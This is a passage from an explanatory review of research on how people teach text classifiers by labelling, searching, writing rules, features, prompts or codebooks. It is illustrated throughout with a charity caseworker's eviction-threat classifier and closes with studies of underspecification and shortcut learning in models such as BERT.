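A tool can instead help the teacher look for errors in places she would not think to search. *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) displays unlabelled web pages as dots inside a circle, with each dot coloured by the classifier's prediction. The user drags a page to the edge to make an "anchor", and pages with similar wording move towards it. The caseworker could make an anchor from a few emails about lockouts, then look near it for emails the classifier had marked harmless.

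To test the tool, the researchers damaged a classifier for cooking pages by removing 25 of its 37 features and reducing each of the others to a single word or phrase. The damaged classifier labelled all 309 of its training pages correctly, but only 75.8% of the test pages. Sixteen employees of a large software company, all with some training in machine learning, then had 20 minutes to find its mistakes among about 3,700 unlabelled pages.

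The 16 participants found an average of 41 errors each. The classifier was wrong on 25.5% of the unlabelled pages, so someone reading at random would need about 160 pages to find that many. With uncertainty sampling, 47.8% of the chosen pages were errors, but 15 of the 16 participants had a higher rate. This comparison may overstate the participants' advantage, because they were told to label pages on which they disagreed with the classifier and could skip the others. A sampling program can't read a page before choosing it.

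Feature blindness occurs when the classifier still gets a page wrong after training on its correct label. Such pages made up 24.0% of the unlabelled pages but only 8.7% of those that uncertainty sampling chose. Again, all but one of the people found them at a higher rate than any of the sampling programs did. This supports the idea that people can find gaps in a classifier that its own uncertainty does not reveal.

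But the errors people found were not especially good training examples. Chen and colleagues restored the 37 features, added each person's pages to the training set and measured accuracy on the test pages. Everyone's classifier beat the one trained with uncertainty sampling, but only three people's classifiers beat those trained on random pages. A page about cooking insects, for instance, exposes a real gap in the classifier but does little to improve it on ordinary recipes, and the test set had no insect recipes, so fixing that gap could not raise the measured accuracy. The caseworker might still care a great deal about an unusual threat that barely changes the overall score.

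Errors were common in this experiment, where half the pages were about cooking and a quarter of the predictions were wrong. Even so, at a typical moment the anchors made only about 13% of the errors stand out from their surroundings, so a user who checked every suspicious dot would have missed most of the errors.

In the second study, *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), 14 people, again with some knowledge of machine learning, built classifiers almost from scratch. They spent 20 minutes on each of two topics in a collection of 11,314 online messages. For one topic they used a new version of AnchorViz, with anchors made from word lists, and for the other, uncertainty sampling and keyword search. The tool told them when a label was wrong and asked them to correct it.

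People using AnchorViz gave an average of 25 labels for messages about cars and 27 for messages about gun politics, compared with 36 and 48 with the other interface. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 79% for cars with both interfaces and, for guns, 69% with AnchorViz and 68% with the other. Classifiers built with AnchorViz scored higher on a measure that combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs, with 0.90 against 0.86 for cars and 0.82 against 0.77 for guns, where 1 is a perfect score. Each average comes from seven people, and the researchers did not test the differences between the interfaces for significance.

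Every session lasted 20 minutes, so fewer labels did not mean less work. People using AnchorViz spent more of that time moving anchors and deciding what to open, which may have given them better ideas for features. When the researchers kept only the word lists and trained on all the available labels, the lists made with AnchorViz gave 18% higher recall for gun politics. The labels from the uncertainty interface did slightly better when the researchers kept only the labels and used a bag of words.

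### Forty-five minutes with 90,000 articles

Unlike the caseworker, the people in the AnchorViz studies knew some machine learning. Wall and colleagues tested people more like her. The researchers first watched six experienced teachers build a classifier for film and television articles and identified four phases in their work.

- In the cold start, most searched by keyword for positive examples, and several then sampled at random for negative ones. They made a few rough features and did not worry about errors.
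- In the boundary phase, they used uncertainty sampling to separate the positive and negative examples more clearly.
- In the challenge phase, they tried to break the model by switching between sampling methods and looking for wrong predictions.
- In the testing phase, they fetched a batch of predicted positives and counted how many were right, without adding labels or features.

The experts moved back and forth between the last three phases. None fixed every training error as it appeared, and they generally tolerated errors on up to about a fifth of their labels. Only one of the six reached the testing phase in the 35 minutes. The others said testing was important but they had run out of time.

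For the main experiment, Wall and colleagues recruited 24 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning and three more experts. The novices watched about 15 minutes of training videos and had to pass a quiz. Everyone then had 45 minutes to build a classifier to find travel and tourism articles in the same collection of 90,000. Half the novices received pop-up advice based on the experts' habits, such as to check ten predicted positives after every 50 labels. A researcher watching the screen sent the advice, though the novices believed it came from the software.

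| | Experts | Guided novices | Unguided novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Average labels | 91 | 72 | 64 |
| Average features | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Median F1 score | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Median self-rating of success, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Guidance had no significant effect on F1 (p = 0.34), but with 12 people in each group, the experiment was probably too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.8 standard deviations. Guided novices rated the work as less mentally demanding (median 3.5 against 5), but this difference was not significant either.

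Wall and colleagues conclude that novices built models "not far behind" those of experts. The median scores are close, but a median of three experts is an unreliable benchmark. All the scores are also low. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.24 and equal precision and recall would find 480 of the charity's 2,000 threatened households and raise 1,520 false alarms. In some collections, selecting every item would score about as well. If one article in eight were about travel, for example, selecting all 90,000 would give an F1 score of 0.22.

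The researchers did not expect good models after 45 minutes and called for longer sessions. The experiment supports the claim that beginners can quickly learn to use the tool and get results in the same range as experienced users, but it does not show that either group can build a classifier the charity could rely on.

The testing phase might not reveal the problem, because it measures only precision. A classifier with 90% precision and 17.5% recall also has an F1 score of 0.29.

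Teachers who created more features tended to build classifiers with lower F1 scores, with a correlation of −0.47. Wall and colleagues think the extra features probably made the classifiers overfit the training examples. Teachers may also have kept adding features because their classifiers were performing poorly.

### When a language model helps to choose

Language models can take over much of the search for examples. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method that Google uses to find unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a huge collection of advertisements from a written description. The system then groups them by similarity and looks for very similar advertisements with opposite labels. Experts label these confusing pairs, and the system uses some of their labels to train the model and the rest to test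 it.

The researchers compared this with training on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With fewer than 500 expert-labelled examples, the larger of two models improved its kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The smaller model's kappa hardly changed.

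Choosing better examples may not be the main reason for the improvement. The crowd workers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (kappas of 0.59 and 0.41), so the new method changed both the examples and the quality of the labels. Training on 500 random advertisements with expert labels would have helped separate the two effects.

Krause and Chang also have a stopping rule. They stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or when it no longer improves. In these experiments, every model stopped improving before it reached the experts' level of agreement. On the easier task, the experts' kappa was 0.81. If the model and the experts each marked 40% of the test advertisements as unsafe, a kappa of 0.56 would mean that the model and the experts agreed on about 79% of all the test advertisements, while two experts would agree on about 91%.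 A plateau shows that continuing with this method would improve the classifier little, but the classifier may still be much worse than a person.

The method could also miss the charity's locks email. If the language model labelled every email about changed locks as harmless, none of them would have a close neighbour with the opposite label, and the caseworker would never see one. A current model would probably recognize changed locks as a threat if given a good definition, but it may consistently get other kinds of threat wrong.

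Other recent methods address the start of teaching, when the learner has too few labeled examples for its uncertainty to be informative. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) trains a model on synthetic pairs of passages before any person labels one, then has people correct its answers on the pairs it selects. The caseworker could likewise start with 50 imaginary threats written by a language model. For medical reviews, *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) draws the first articles from groups of similar ones and then switches to uncertainty sampling, because this combination did best in earlier simulations. This method doesn't require the caseworker to guess how threats are worded, but it could easily merge a group as small as 40 emails in 100,000 into a larger one.

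People can also give more than a label each time. In *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people ranked items or picked the best example from a set. When the task was to judge whether words are positive or negative, an algorithm that weighed the value of each question against the time needed to answer it cut learning time by more than 57% compared with asking only for labels. The caseworker might save less, because ranking five words takes a few seconds but ranking five emails means reading all of them.

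In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), the learner chooses the texts and a language model labels them, with no person involved in either step. This is cheap, but a caseworker who used it would control neither the examples nor the labels, and any mistake the language model made consistently would become part of the training data.

### Who finds the errors, and who can tell when to stop

People seem better than uncertainty sampling at finding errors caused by an idea the learner is missing, provided they have a tool that shows them where to look. Uncertainty sampling is better at improving a learner that already has suitable features, and it takes less thought. The caseworker should probably search for her first examples, let the learner choose for a while, and then look for kinds of threat it has missed. None of these experiments tested that whole sequence with domain experts on a category as rare as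 hers.

There is much less evidence that teachers can tell when they are done. In the MATE experiment, unguided novices often did not know what to do once the model fitted all their labels, even though its F1 scores left a lot of room for improvement. An AnchorViz user wanted help escaping "a local optimum where everything seems to be working right", and others asked for summary statistics so they could judge whether the classifier was ready.

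Feeling productive is also a poor guide to how good a classifier is. One woman in the second AnchorViz study complained that she had labelled only about ten more messages, but with 23 labels and ten features she had built the best car classifier in the study, with an accuracy of 88.5%. In the MATE experiment, all three groups gave themselves a median rating of 4 out of 7, so most people did not think they had done very well. Those ratings do not show whether the people with better classifiers knew theirs were better.

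The 37 non-programmers in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* had trouble improving their filters after the first attempt, whether they labelled examples, wrote rules or wrote prompts. Statistical rules for deciding when to stop rely less on the teacher's judgement, but somebody has to read a random sample of the emails that the classifier did not select.

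## Experiments on editing features, rules and written definitions

Suppose the caseworker's list of threat words includes "notice", and she finds three false alarms among the selected emails. One sender did not notice that the office closes early on Fridays, one is a volunteer giving notice, and one wants the charity to put up a notice about a jumble sale. "Notice" is the only listed word in each email, so she deletes it from the list.

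With the weights used earlier, where z = −2 + 3f, the probability for all three emails drops from 0.52 to 0.12, and the classifier stops selecting them, as she intended. But "notice" was also the only listed word in emails from five tenants, one of whom wrote, "He's given me two months' notice and I've nowhere to go," so the probability for those emails drops to 0.12 too.

If this is the classifier from the first example, which selected 1,600 emails, the edit changes its results as follows.

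| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails selected | 1,600 | 1,592 |
| Threats among them | 1,200 | 1,195 |
| Precision | 75.00% | 75.06% |
| Recall | 60.00% | 59.75% |
| Wrong predictions in the archive | 1,200 | 1,202 |

She fixed the three emails she was looking at but broke five others, so the classifier now makes two more mistakes than before, and five more households will not get a call. Precision, the one figure she can estimate by reading selected emails, has still gone up slightly.

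She could find them if the tool listed every email whose classification had changed. The list would have eight emails and take under three minutes to read, though it would be longer if the learner also refitted its weights. It would show the side effects of the edit, but not the 800 households the classifier was already missing.

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) is about edits that look right locally but harm accuracy overall. Most experiments on editing report only the net effect on a labelled test set, which shows whether the edits helped on balance. An average gain can still hide substantial harm from some edits.

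### Keywords from students and crowd workers

*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) describes an early email program that sorted messages into five folders. The program showed the ten keywords behind each prediction, and users could add keywords, remove them or give them more weight. After each round of feedback, it marked in red every message whose predicted folder had changed, which gave users something close to a list of changes.

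The researchers recruited 43 students with no background in computer science as teachers and gave them 40 minutes to work with 50 messages from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Data corruption destroyed 13 of the logs, so the accuracy results cover 30 students.

In earlier work, the researchers had treated users' feedback as constraints on the learner, which barely changed its accuracy or lowered it. This time they used the keywords to create labels. For each unlabelled message, the program added up the weights of the student's keywords for each folder. It took the ten messages with the widest gap between the highest-scoring folder and the second highest, and added them to the training data. One keyword could therefore produce several labels that the student had not given.

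Stumpf and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,051 other messages. Keyword feedback beat training on the same messages with their correct folders for 60% of the 30 students. It also beat training on the students' own folder choices for 60%, though not all the same students. The second comparison is the better test of the keywords, because both classifiers learned from the same folder choices. These results are weak evidence that keywords help a typical user, because 18 or more of 30 students would come out ahead about 18% of the time even if keywords were as likely to hurt as to help. They are much better evidence that keywords can make a large difference in either direction, since the best student gained 45% in accuracy and the worst lost 47%.

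The students sorted other people's mail, and put only 64.2% of it in the folder its owner had chosen. Those who took longer between messages tended to end up with better classifiers, which suggests that taking care helped.

The classifiers were also unstable at first. One of them correctly sorted many messages from a folder called "Systems" after 50 training examples, but almost none after 51. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only after about 70 examples. The researchers tested this by adding correctly labelled messages one at a time, without keyword feedback, so the swings came at least partly from the small amount of training data.

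However, the keyword seemed to be the cause to a student who had just changed it. Twelve of the 43 students complained about what the researchers call a "wall of red". One wrote, "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder." Another 16 thought the system learned too little from what they told it. The red marks helped somewhat, since students were more likely to undo a change if it moved many messages to the wrong folders. But students undid only 1.32% of their keyword changes. A caseworker can check eight changed emails, but she is unlikely to check a whole inbox after every edit.

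Three of these researchers later worked with Kulesza on *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), which describes a tool called EluciDebug. Lee and Kahng summarize explanatory debugging as giving people explanations that help them understand how the system works, so that they correct it more effectively.

In a larger experiment in 2012, Settles and Zhu tested whether ordinary internet users could teach a classifier with words as well as labels (*Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*). They used DUALIST, a tool that prompts people to label both documents and single words, for example by marking "excellent" as a sign of a positive review. People can also add words without being prompted. An earlier test had gone well, but its five subjects were all computer science researchers.

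This time the teachers were paid crowd workers. After the researchers excluded spammers and people with technical problems, 171 remained. Each used one of three versions of the tool. One was the full tool. The other two accepted only document labels, and one of these chose the documents by active learning while the other chose them at random.

The first task was to sort messages into four scientific topics in six minutes, and people with the full tool trained significantly better classifiers than either other group. The second task was to separate positive from negative film reviews in ten minutes. Results for the three versions did not differ significantly overall, although the best quarter of the full tool's users did much better than people with the other versions.

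Settles and Zhu looked for what distinguished the successful users. Of the 32 people who used the full tool on film reviews, eight volunteered between 21 and 62 words, 13 between one and 15, and 11 none. Each volunteered word was associated with an extra 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, or about six points for 30 words. Labelling more documents, or more of the words the tool suggested, had no clear effect.

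People chose how many words to volunteer, so the words may not have caused the improvement. Those who typed in 40 words may also have read the reviews more carefully. On the science topics, the classifiers were somewhat better when people spread their words evenly over the four categories, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The caseworker could easily neglect that balance, because she can think of many threat words but might not think to list words such as "raffle" and "newsletter" for the harmless emails.

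### Rules that the software proposes

Since many people volunteer no words at all, a tool might do better to suggest some. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, describe a system called INTERVAL that proposes whole rules. A rule here gives the same label to every text that matches a pattern, and the classifier then trains on those labels. The system repeats four steps:

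1. It picks an unlabelled text from a group of similar texts on which the classifier's predictions are mixed, and the expert labels it.
2. It looks for rules that match this text and give it the expert's label. A rule must match at least 100 unlabelled texts and be right on at least 75% of the labelled texts it matches.
3. The expert accepts or rejects the best candidate.
4. The classifier retrains on the expert's labels and on the labels that the accepted rules produce.

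A rule can combine up to three conditions. Some check words or grammar, while others depend on how a pre-trained language model fills in a blank. For a restaurant review, the system adds the sentence "Overall, the experience is ___". If the model's most likely words include "terrible", the review matches a rule for negative reviews, even if it doesn't contain that word. The charity might use "The sender is afraid of losing their ___" and look for "home". This condition could match the email about the locks, which mentions neither eviction nor a home.

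Karamanolakis and colleagues tested the system on six standard collections with a simulated expert. The classifier started with 20 labelled texts per category. The expert then had a budget of 100 answers, either all labels or half labels and half rules. The table compares INTERVAL with the best active-learning method, using F1 scores averaged over the categories. The last column gives the most labels' worth of the budget that each rule could use with rules and labels together still doing at least as well as labels alone.

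| Collection | Labels only | Labels and rules | Highest price of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments (spam or not) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 4 labels |
| Text messages (spam or not) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4 labels |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 8 labels |
| Yelp reviews (positive or negative) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 9 labels |
| Web questions (six types) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2 labels |
| News articles (four topics) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 4 labels |

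On the Yelp reviews, ten labels and ten rules did as well as 100 labels. Each rule therefore replaced nine labels, so judging a rule could take up to nine times as long as labelling a review and still be worthwhile. The average ratio was 5.2, and the ratio for the web questions was two.

Unlike a caseworker, the simulated expert could check each proposed rule against the correct labels of all the texts the rule matched. It accepted the rule if it was right often enough, which a person would have to guess. In one example, the system proposed labelling every article that contains "international" as world news. The simulated expert rejected this rule because the word also appears in articles on other topics, such as business. Someone who had just read an article about India's prime minister might well have accepted it. Karamanolakis and colleagues say that a definitive test with real experts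 would have been too expensive.

They also studied rules that human experts had written for the same six collections, trying more than 1,000 combinations of rule sets and training methods on each. The precision of the rules mattered more than how many texts they covered, so a caseworker has good reason to reject a broad but imprecise rule. But better rules did not always produce a better classifier. On the YouTube comments, some rule sets with an F1 score of 0.2 or less trained classifiers that scored 0.8 or more. The caseworker therefore cannot tell from a rule alone how it will affect the finished classifier.

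The requirement that a suggested rule match at least 100 texts would also cause trouble for the charity. Only 40 emails are about changed locks, so the system could never suggest a rule that matched only those emails, and the caseworker would have to write it herself.

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write rules without programming, and a language model suggests additions. Users collect phrases into groups, such as "agree with" and "trust" in a group called "support". A rule then connects a sequence of groups to a label. One rule might treat a phrase from "support" as favourable, and another might treat a negation followed by "support" as unfavourable. The second would apply to "I do not agree with Smith being president."

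When two rules match the same words, the tool applies the longer one, or the newer one if they are equally long. This makes the tool predictable, but a new rule can override an older one that the user has not changed. The tool can show the user texts for which different sets of rules give different results, texts for which a trained model's predictions are uncertain, and texts that no rule matches. The locks email would start in the last group, along with tens of thousands of others.

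The experiment used real people, but all 36 had a computer science background. Nine labelled texts by hand in Doccano, nine wrote rules as code in Snorkel, and the other 18 used DALL. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, label the texts without human help.

The first task was to decide whether each of 370 restaurant reviews was positive or negative about the food. DALL's users reached about the same accuracy as the hand labellers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and clearly higher accuracy than the Snorkel users. The second task had 10,000 short texts, too many to label by hand in the time available, and DALL's users reached 85% accuracy significantly faster than the others. At that accuracy, the charity would get 15,000 wrong predictions. Nine of DALL's users had kept their rules from the restaurant task, and their accuracy rose quickly.

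Li and colleagues then asked 18 people who were new to DALL to sort news articles into four topics, each using one of three versions of the tool. People who could only write rules soon stopped making much progress, and said the tool kept showing them articles their rules already covered. Accuracy was higher when active learning chose which articles to show, and highest when the language model also suggested labels and rules. Participants said they could often just follow its suggestions. That saves time, but the accuracy figures do not measure how many correct labels people changed because of a suggestion.

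### Labels, rules and prompts compared

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* is the most direct comparison of the three ways of teaching. Its teachers were 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates. They imagined running a YouTube channel and wanting to filter comments on videos about gun control. Each began by marking 100 comments "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste, removing 35 on average. These comments became that person's test set.

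Each person then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One tool trained a classifier on their labels, using uncertainty sampling to choose the comments. Another applied keyword rules they wrote, and the third was the GPT-4 prompt tool described earlier. The researchers saved a copy of each classifier every 30 seconds. The table shows how much higher the average F1 score was for prompts than for each of the other two tools.

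| Time spent | Lead over labels | Lead over rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 10 minutes | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 15 minutes | 0.141 | 0.105 |

All these differences are statistically significant. On average, prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, while rules were still improving at the end. By the end, the lead of prompts over rules had shrunk by about a third, and it is unclear from the experiment whether it would have shrunk further in an hour.

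Prompts performed better than rules because their recall was 0.23 higher after 15 minutes. Precision was about the same, and accuracy differed by only 0.001. In a typical test set with 35 unwanted comments, the higher recall means that prompts caught about eight more of them. Since accuracy was almost equal, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the person wanted to keep.

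A YouTuber might accept that trade-off, but the charity could not. Eight of the 65 comments that a typical person wanted to keep is 12%, and the same rate on the charity's 98,000 harmless emails would give about 12,000 false alarms. The real number should be much lower, because it is easier to tell a newsletter from a threat of eviction than to tell two angry comments about guns apart. Even so, an edit that improves F1 on a balanced test set can be a bad edit for a rare category.

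People got stuck in different ways with each tool. With labels, they could not target a particular mistake. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Precision with labels rose quickly in the first five minutes, but it started so low that it never caught up with precision with the other two tools.

People using rules could see which word had caused a mistake. This helped if they had forgotten a spelling or a synonym, but not if the same word was harmless in some comments and offensive in others. The precision of their rules fell during the first five minutes and then stayed level. Participants tended to extend their rules and prompts to new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing what they had already written, because narrowing took more thought. Such additions would raise recall but do little for precision.

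When writing prompts, participants struggled to explain differences of degree. One could not get the model to separate minor insults from seriously harmful attacks, and another could not get it to separate threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot". Sometimes an edit had no effect even on the comment it was meant to address. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt and found that the model "still wouldn't remove it". Another could not work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". Current models probably make fewer such mistakes than the late-2023 version of GPT-4 used in the experiment, but users still have to tell them how bad an insult must be before they should remove it.

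Participants also had less unpleasant reading to do when writing prompts. They looked at an average of 53 comments, compared with 127 when writing rules and 133 when labelling. Seeing fewer comments also gave them fewer chances to notice side effects. When asked which tool they would want to use in real life, participants did not significantly prefer any of the three.

### Rewriting a definition

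Without labelled examples to test against, rewriting a prompt may do as much harm as good. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people repeatedly revised a prompt for labelling data, with no correct labels to measure their progress against. After four or more revisions, only nine had improved the accuracy of the labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on that experiment, cite it in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*.

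Lee and Kahng built a tool that shows the side effects of each prompt revision. It writes example inputs that the current prompt may handle badly, and the user marks the model's answers as right or wrong, giving a reason for each wrong one. The tool then writes three similar cases to check whether the reason applies to them too, and suggests new wording for the prompt. All these cases are added to a test set, which the tool reruns after each revision to show the old and new answers side by side.

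The first test of the method used simulated teachers, which were four sets of fixed rules about which comments to allow, each applied to a student forum and to restaurant reviews. The starting prompts agreed with the rules on 40.3% of the held-out comments. One revision based on a single failure raised this to 42.8%, or to 50.2% when the revision also used a reason and similar cases. Fixing one bad answer therefore did little for the others unless the tool also worked out what kind of mistake it was. In a longer simulation, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 59.1% after seven rounds and then levelled off.

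The real teachers were 16 people recruited through university mailing lists, all of whom had taken a course in AI or had similar experience. Each spent up to ten minutes writing a moderation prompt with the full tool and up to ten with a plain version, in which they had to think of their own test cases. They then labelled 20 real comments they had not seen while writing. The model's answers agreed better with these labels when it used prompts written with the full tool, with an average F1 of 0.69 against 0.56 (p = 0.024). With the plain version, four people made revisions that did not change the model's answer to any of the 20 comments.

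The full tool also found more failures. Participants marked 52% of its test cases as wrong at least once, compared with 27% in the plain version. But the full tool also wrote test cases and suggested wording, so the experiment cannot show how much rerunning the old cases helped. Participants labelled the 20 comments after using each tool, so the tool may have influenced the labels the researchers used to judge it.

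After ten minutes, the average test set had 14 cases. If the caseworker had 14 test emails, probably none would come from a tenant whose only listed threat word was "notice", so rerunning the tests after deleting that word would show no harm. The tool also uses a language model to give a first verdict on each new answer. The user can overrule it, but one participant worried that some people would let the software judge for them instead of thinking for themselves.

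An expert with little time needs to know which parts of a definition to work on. He and colleagues looked for these by having several language models apply the same codebook, a document that defines each category and gives examples. If the models disagree about a text, the codebook may be unclear about it. The researchers used six models from different companies and measured disagreement by

D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ 6,

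where p is the share of the models that chose a given category, and the sum runs over all the categories chosen. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six give different answers. With only two categories, as at the charity, it can't go above 0.39, which is the value for a three-three split. If five models call an email a threat and one does not, D is 0.25.

The project's two real experts, both experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates, were classifying what tutors say to pupils. Their codebook had 29 categories, plus "none". They wrote a first version by January 2026 and then met weekly until July to label transcripts, settle disagreements and improve it. The researchers went back to the January version and had the six models apply it to 6,595 remarks by tutors that the experts had not labelled. They used the disagreements to get three kinds of help from the experts:

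- The experts reviewed changes to the codebook that a language model had drafted from the disagreements. This took each of them about 53 minutes.
- They answered 36 questions each about how to draw the boundaries between categories, without seeing the transcripts. This took about three hours.
- They labelled 60 disputed remarks each and explained their reasons, without seeing the models' answers. This took about 2.8 hours.

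After the questions and the labelling, a language model rewrote the codebook using what the experts had written. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled between January and July.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| January version | 53.4% |
| January version, rewritten by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Experts' own July version | 57.8% |
| Best version based on the experts' answers | 60.5% |
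| Version based on the experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

Accuracy did not improve when the language model rewrote the codebook from the disagreements alone, without help from the experts, presumably because the model had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose. A set of 120 labels with reasons provided that information.

He and colleagues conclude that their method can shorten months of revision to days. But the comparison with the July version is less fair than it looks. The two experts never changed a label once they had agreed on it, even if they later changed the codebook. Some test labels therefore follow older rules, which lowers the July codebook's score wherever its rules are newer. The experts had also spent months labelling tutoring transcripts, including the test remarks, and that experience probably improved the reasons they gave. A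 caseworker with three hours and without that experience may not do as well.

The gain from 53.4% to 64.9% is about 460 more correct answers out of 4,032. This could mean that 460 errors were corrected and none introduced, or that 860 were corrected and 400 introduced. The difference would matter to the charity, because a household that loses its phone call after a revision isn't helped when other households gain one.

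The caseworker could use the same method on her one-sentence definition by running several models on the archive, reading the emails they disagree about, and giving her reasons. That would probably bring up cases her definition leaves open, such as lodgers and houseboats. But as with MATE's comparison of two models, she would not see an email that all the models get wrong in the same way.

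## Tests of what the trained model learned, and whether reviewers notice

Suppose the caseworker has labelled 60 emails, half of them threats. She found the threats in a folder of emails from council tenants, so all 30 contain both "eviction" and "council", and the 30 harmless emails contain neither word. A classifier that selects every email with "eviction" fits all 60 labels, as does one that selects every email with "council" and one that requires both words.

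Another 100,000 emails then arrive, and 2,000 of them are threats. Exactly one of the two words appears in 10,000 of the emails (10%), and the "eviction" rule and the "council" rule give opposite answers on all of these. Suppose 1,000 contain only "eviction", and 700 of those are threats. The other 9,000 contain only "council"; 100 of those are threats, and most of the rest are about bins or council tax. Another 600 emails contain both words, and all of them are threats. The remaining 600 threats contain neither word.

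| What the classifier looks for | Emails selected | Threats among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eviction" | 1,600 | 1,300 | 81% | 65% |
| "council" | 9,600 | 700 | 7% | 35% |
| Both words | 600 | 600 | 100% | 30% |

The caseworker can't find out which of these classifiers she has by rereading her 60 emails. She can tell them apart only with an email that contains one word but not the other, and she hasn't labelled any like that. Meek points out that a teacher can see a generalization error only when she labels a text from outside the training set.

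The rule she gets depends on the learner. The two words always occur together in her labels, so logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights gives them equal weight. Because half of her emails are threats, an email with only one of the words then scores exactly 0.5. A classifier that selects emails scoring above 0.5 would therefore select only those with both words. Uncertainty sampling would at least select the one-word emails for labeling, since it chooses emails with scores near 0.5.

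A neural network starts training from random weights. Depending on those weights, it may end up relying mostly on "eviction" or mostly on "council", and give emails that contain only one of the two words scores close to 0 or 1. Uncertainty sampling would then not select those emails.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

A test set from the same folder of council letters would not help, because all three rules would classify every email in it correctly. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. Such models can still behave very differently on other data.

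One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs of values fit the early case numbers equally well. But in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

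D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They pre-trained BERT five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then trained each copy 20 times, again with different seeds, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate.

The researchers also tested the models on sentences whose wording makes clear who a pronoun refers to, but where a model could instead guess from the usual gender of people in an occupation. They measured how closely each model's guesses followed the actual share of women in each job. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted it.

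A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. In the training data, sentences that follow from each other tend to share many words, so a model can do fairly well by looking for shared words. The researchers therefore tested the models on pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

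Some shortcuts do improve the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink is good evidence only if a doctor has already looked at the spot. The charity would have a similar problem if a colleague had forwarded the worst emails with "urgent" in the subject line. A classifier could score well by relying on "urgent" and then miss households in the unsorted inbox.

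McCoy and D'Amour both knew which shortcuts to test for. More recently, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for them:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program, such as a check for the word "never".
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
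3. The system checks whether the trained classifier over-predicts that label on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some texts without changing their correct label, and the system measures how far the classifier's probability falls.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on the same kind of sentence-pair task. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it. A suspicious pattern in the labels therefore doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. Of 100 edited texts checked, 94 kept their correct label, so the edits were reasonably reliable.

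Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain the models. BERT's accuracy on tests designed to defeat shortcuts rose from about 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points.

*UNMASK* would work poorly on the caseworker's 60 emails. Step three requires harmless emails that contain "council", and she has none. An optional filter also removes patterns found in too many of a category's texts, on the assumption that they help define the category, and "council" is in every threat in her set. The editing step could still work. A language model could remove "council" from a threat, or rewrite "eviction" as "being put out of our home", and a large fall in the score would show that the classifier depends on the word that was removed.

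*UNMASK* can only find patterns that a program can check for in the text. Ravuru and Srivastava note that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. If the threats in the caseworker's emails all came from desperate people and the harmless emails all came from cheerful ones, the classifier might have learned to detect despair, and *UNMASK* would probably miss this.

### Whether a language model follows the definition

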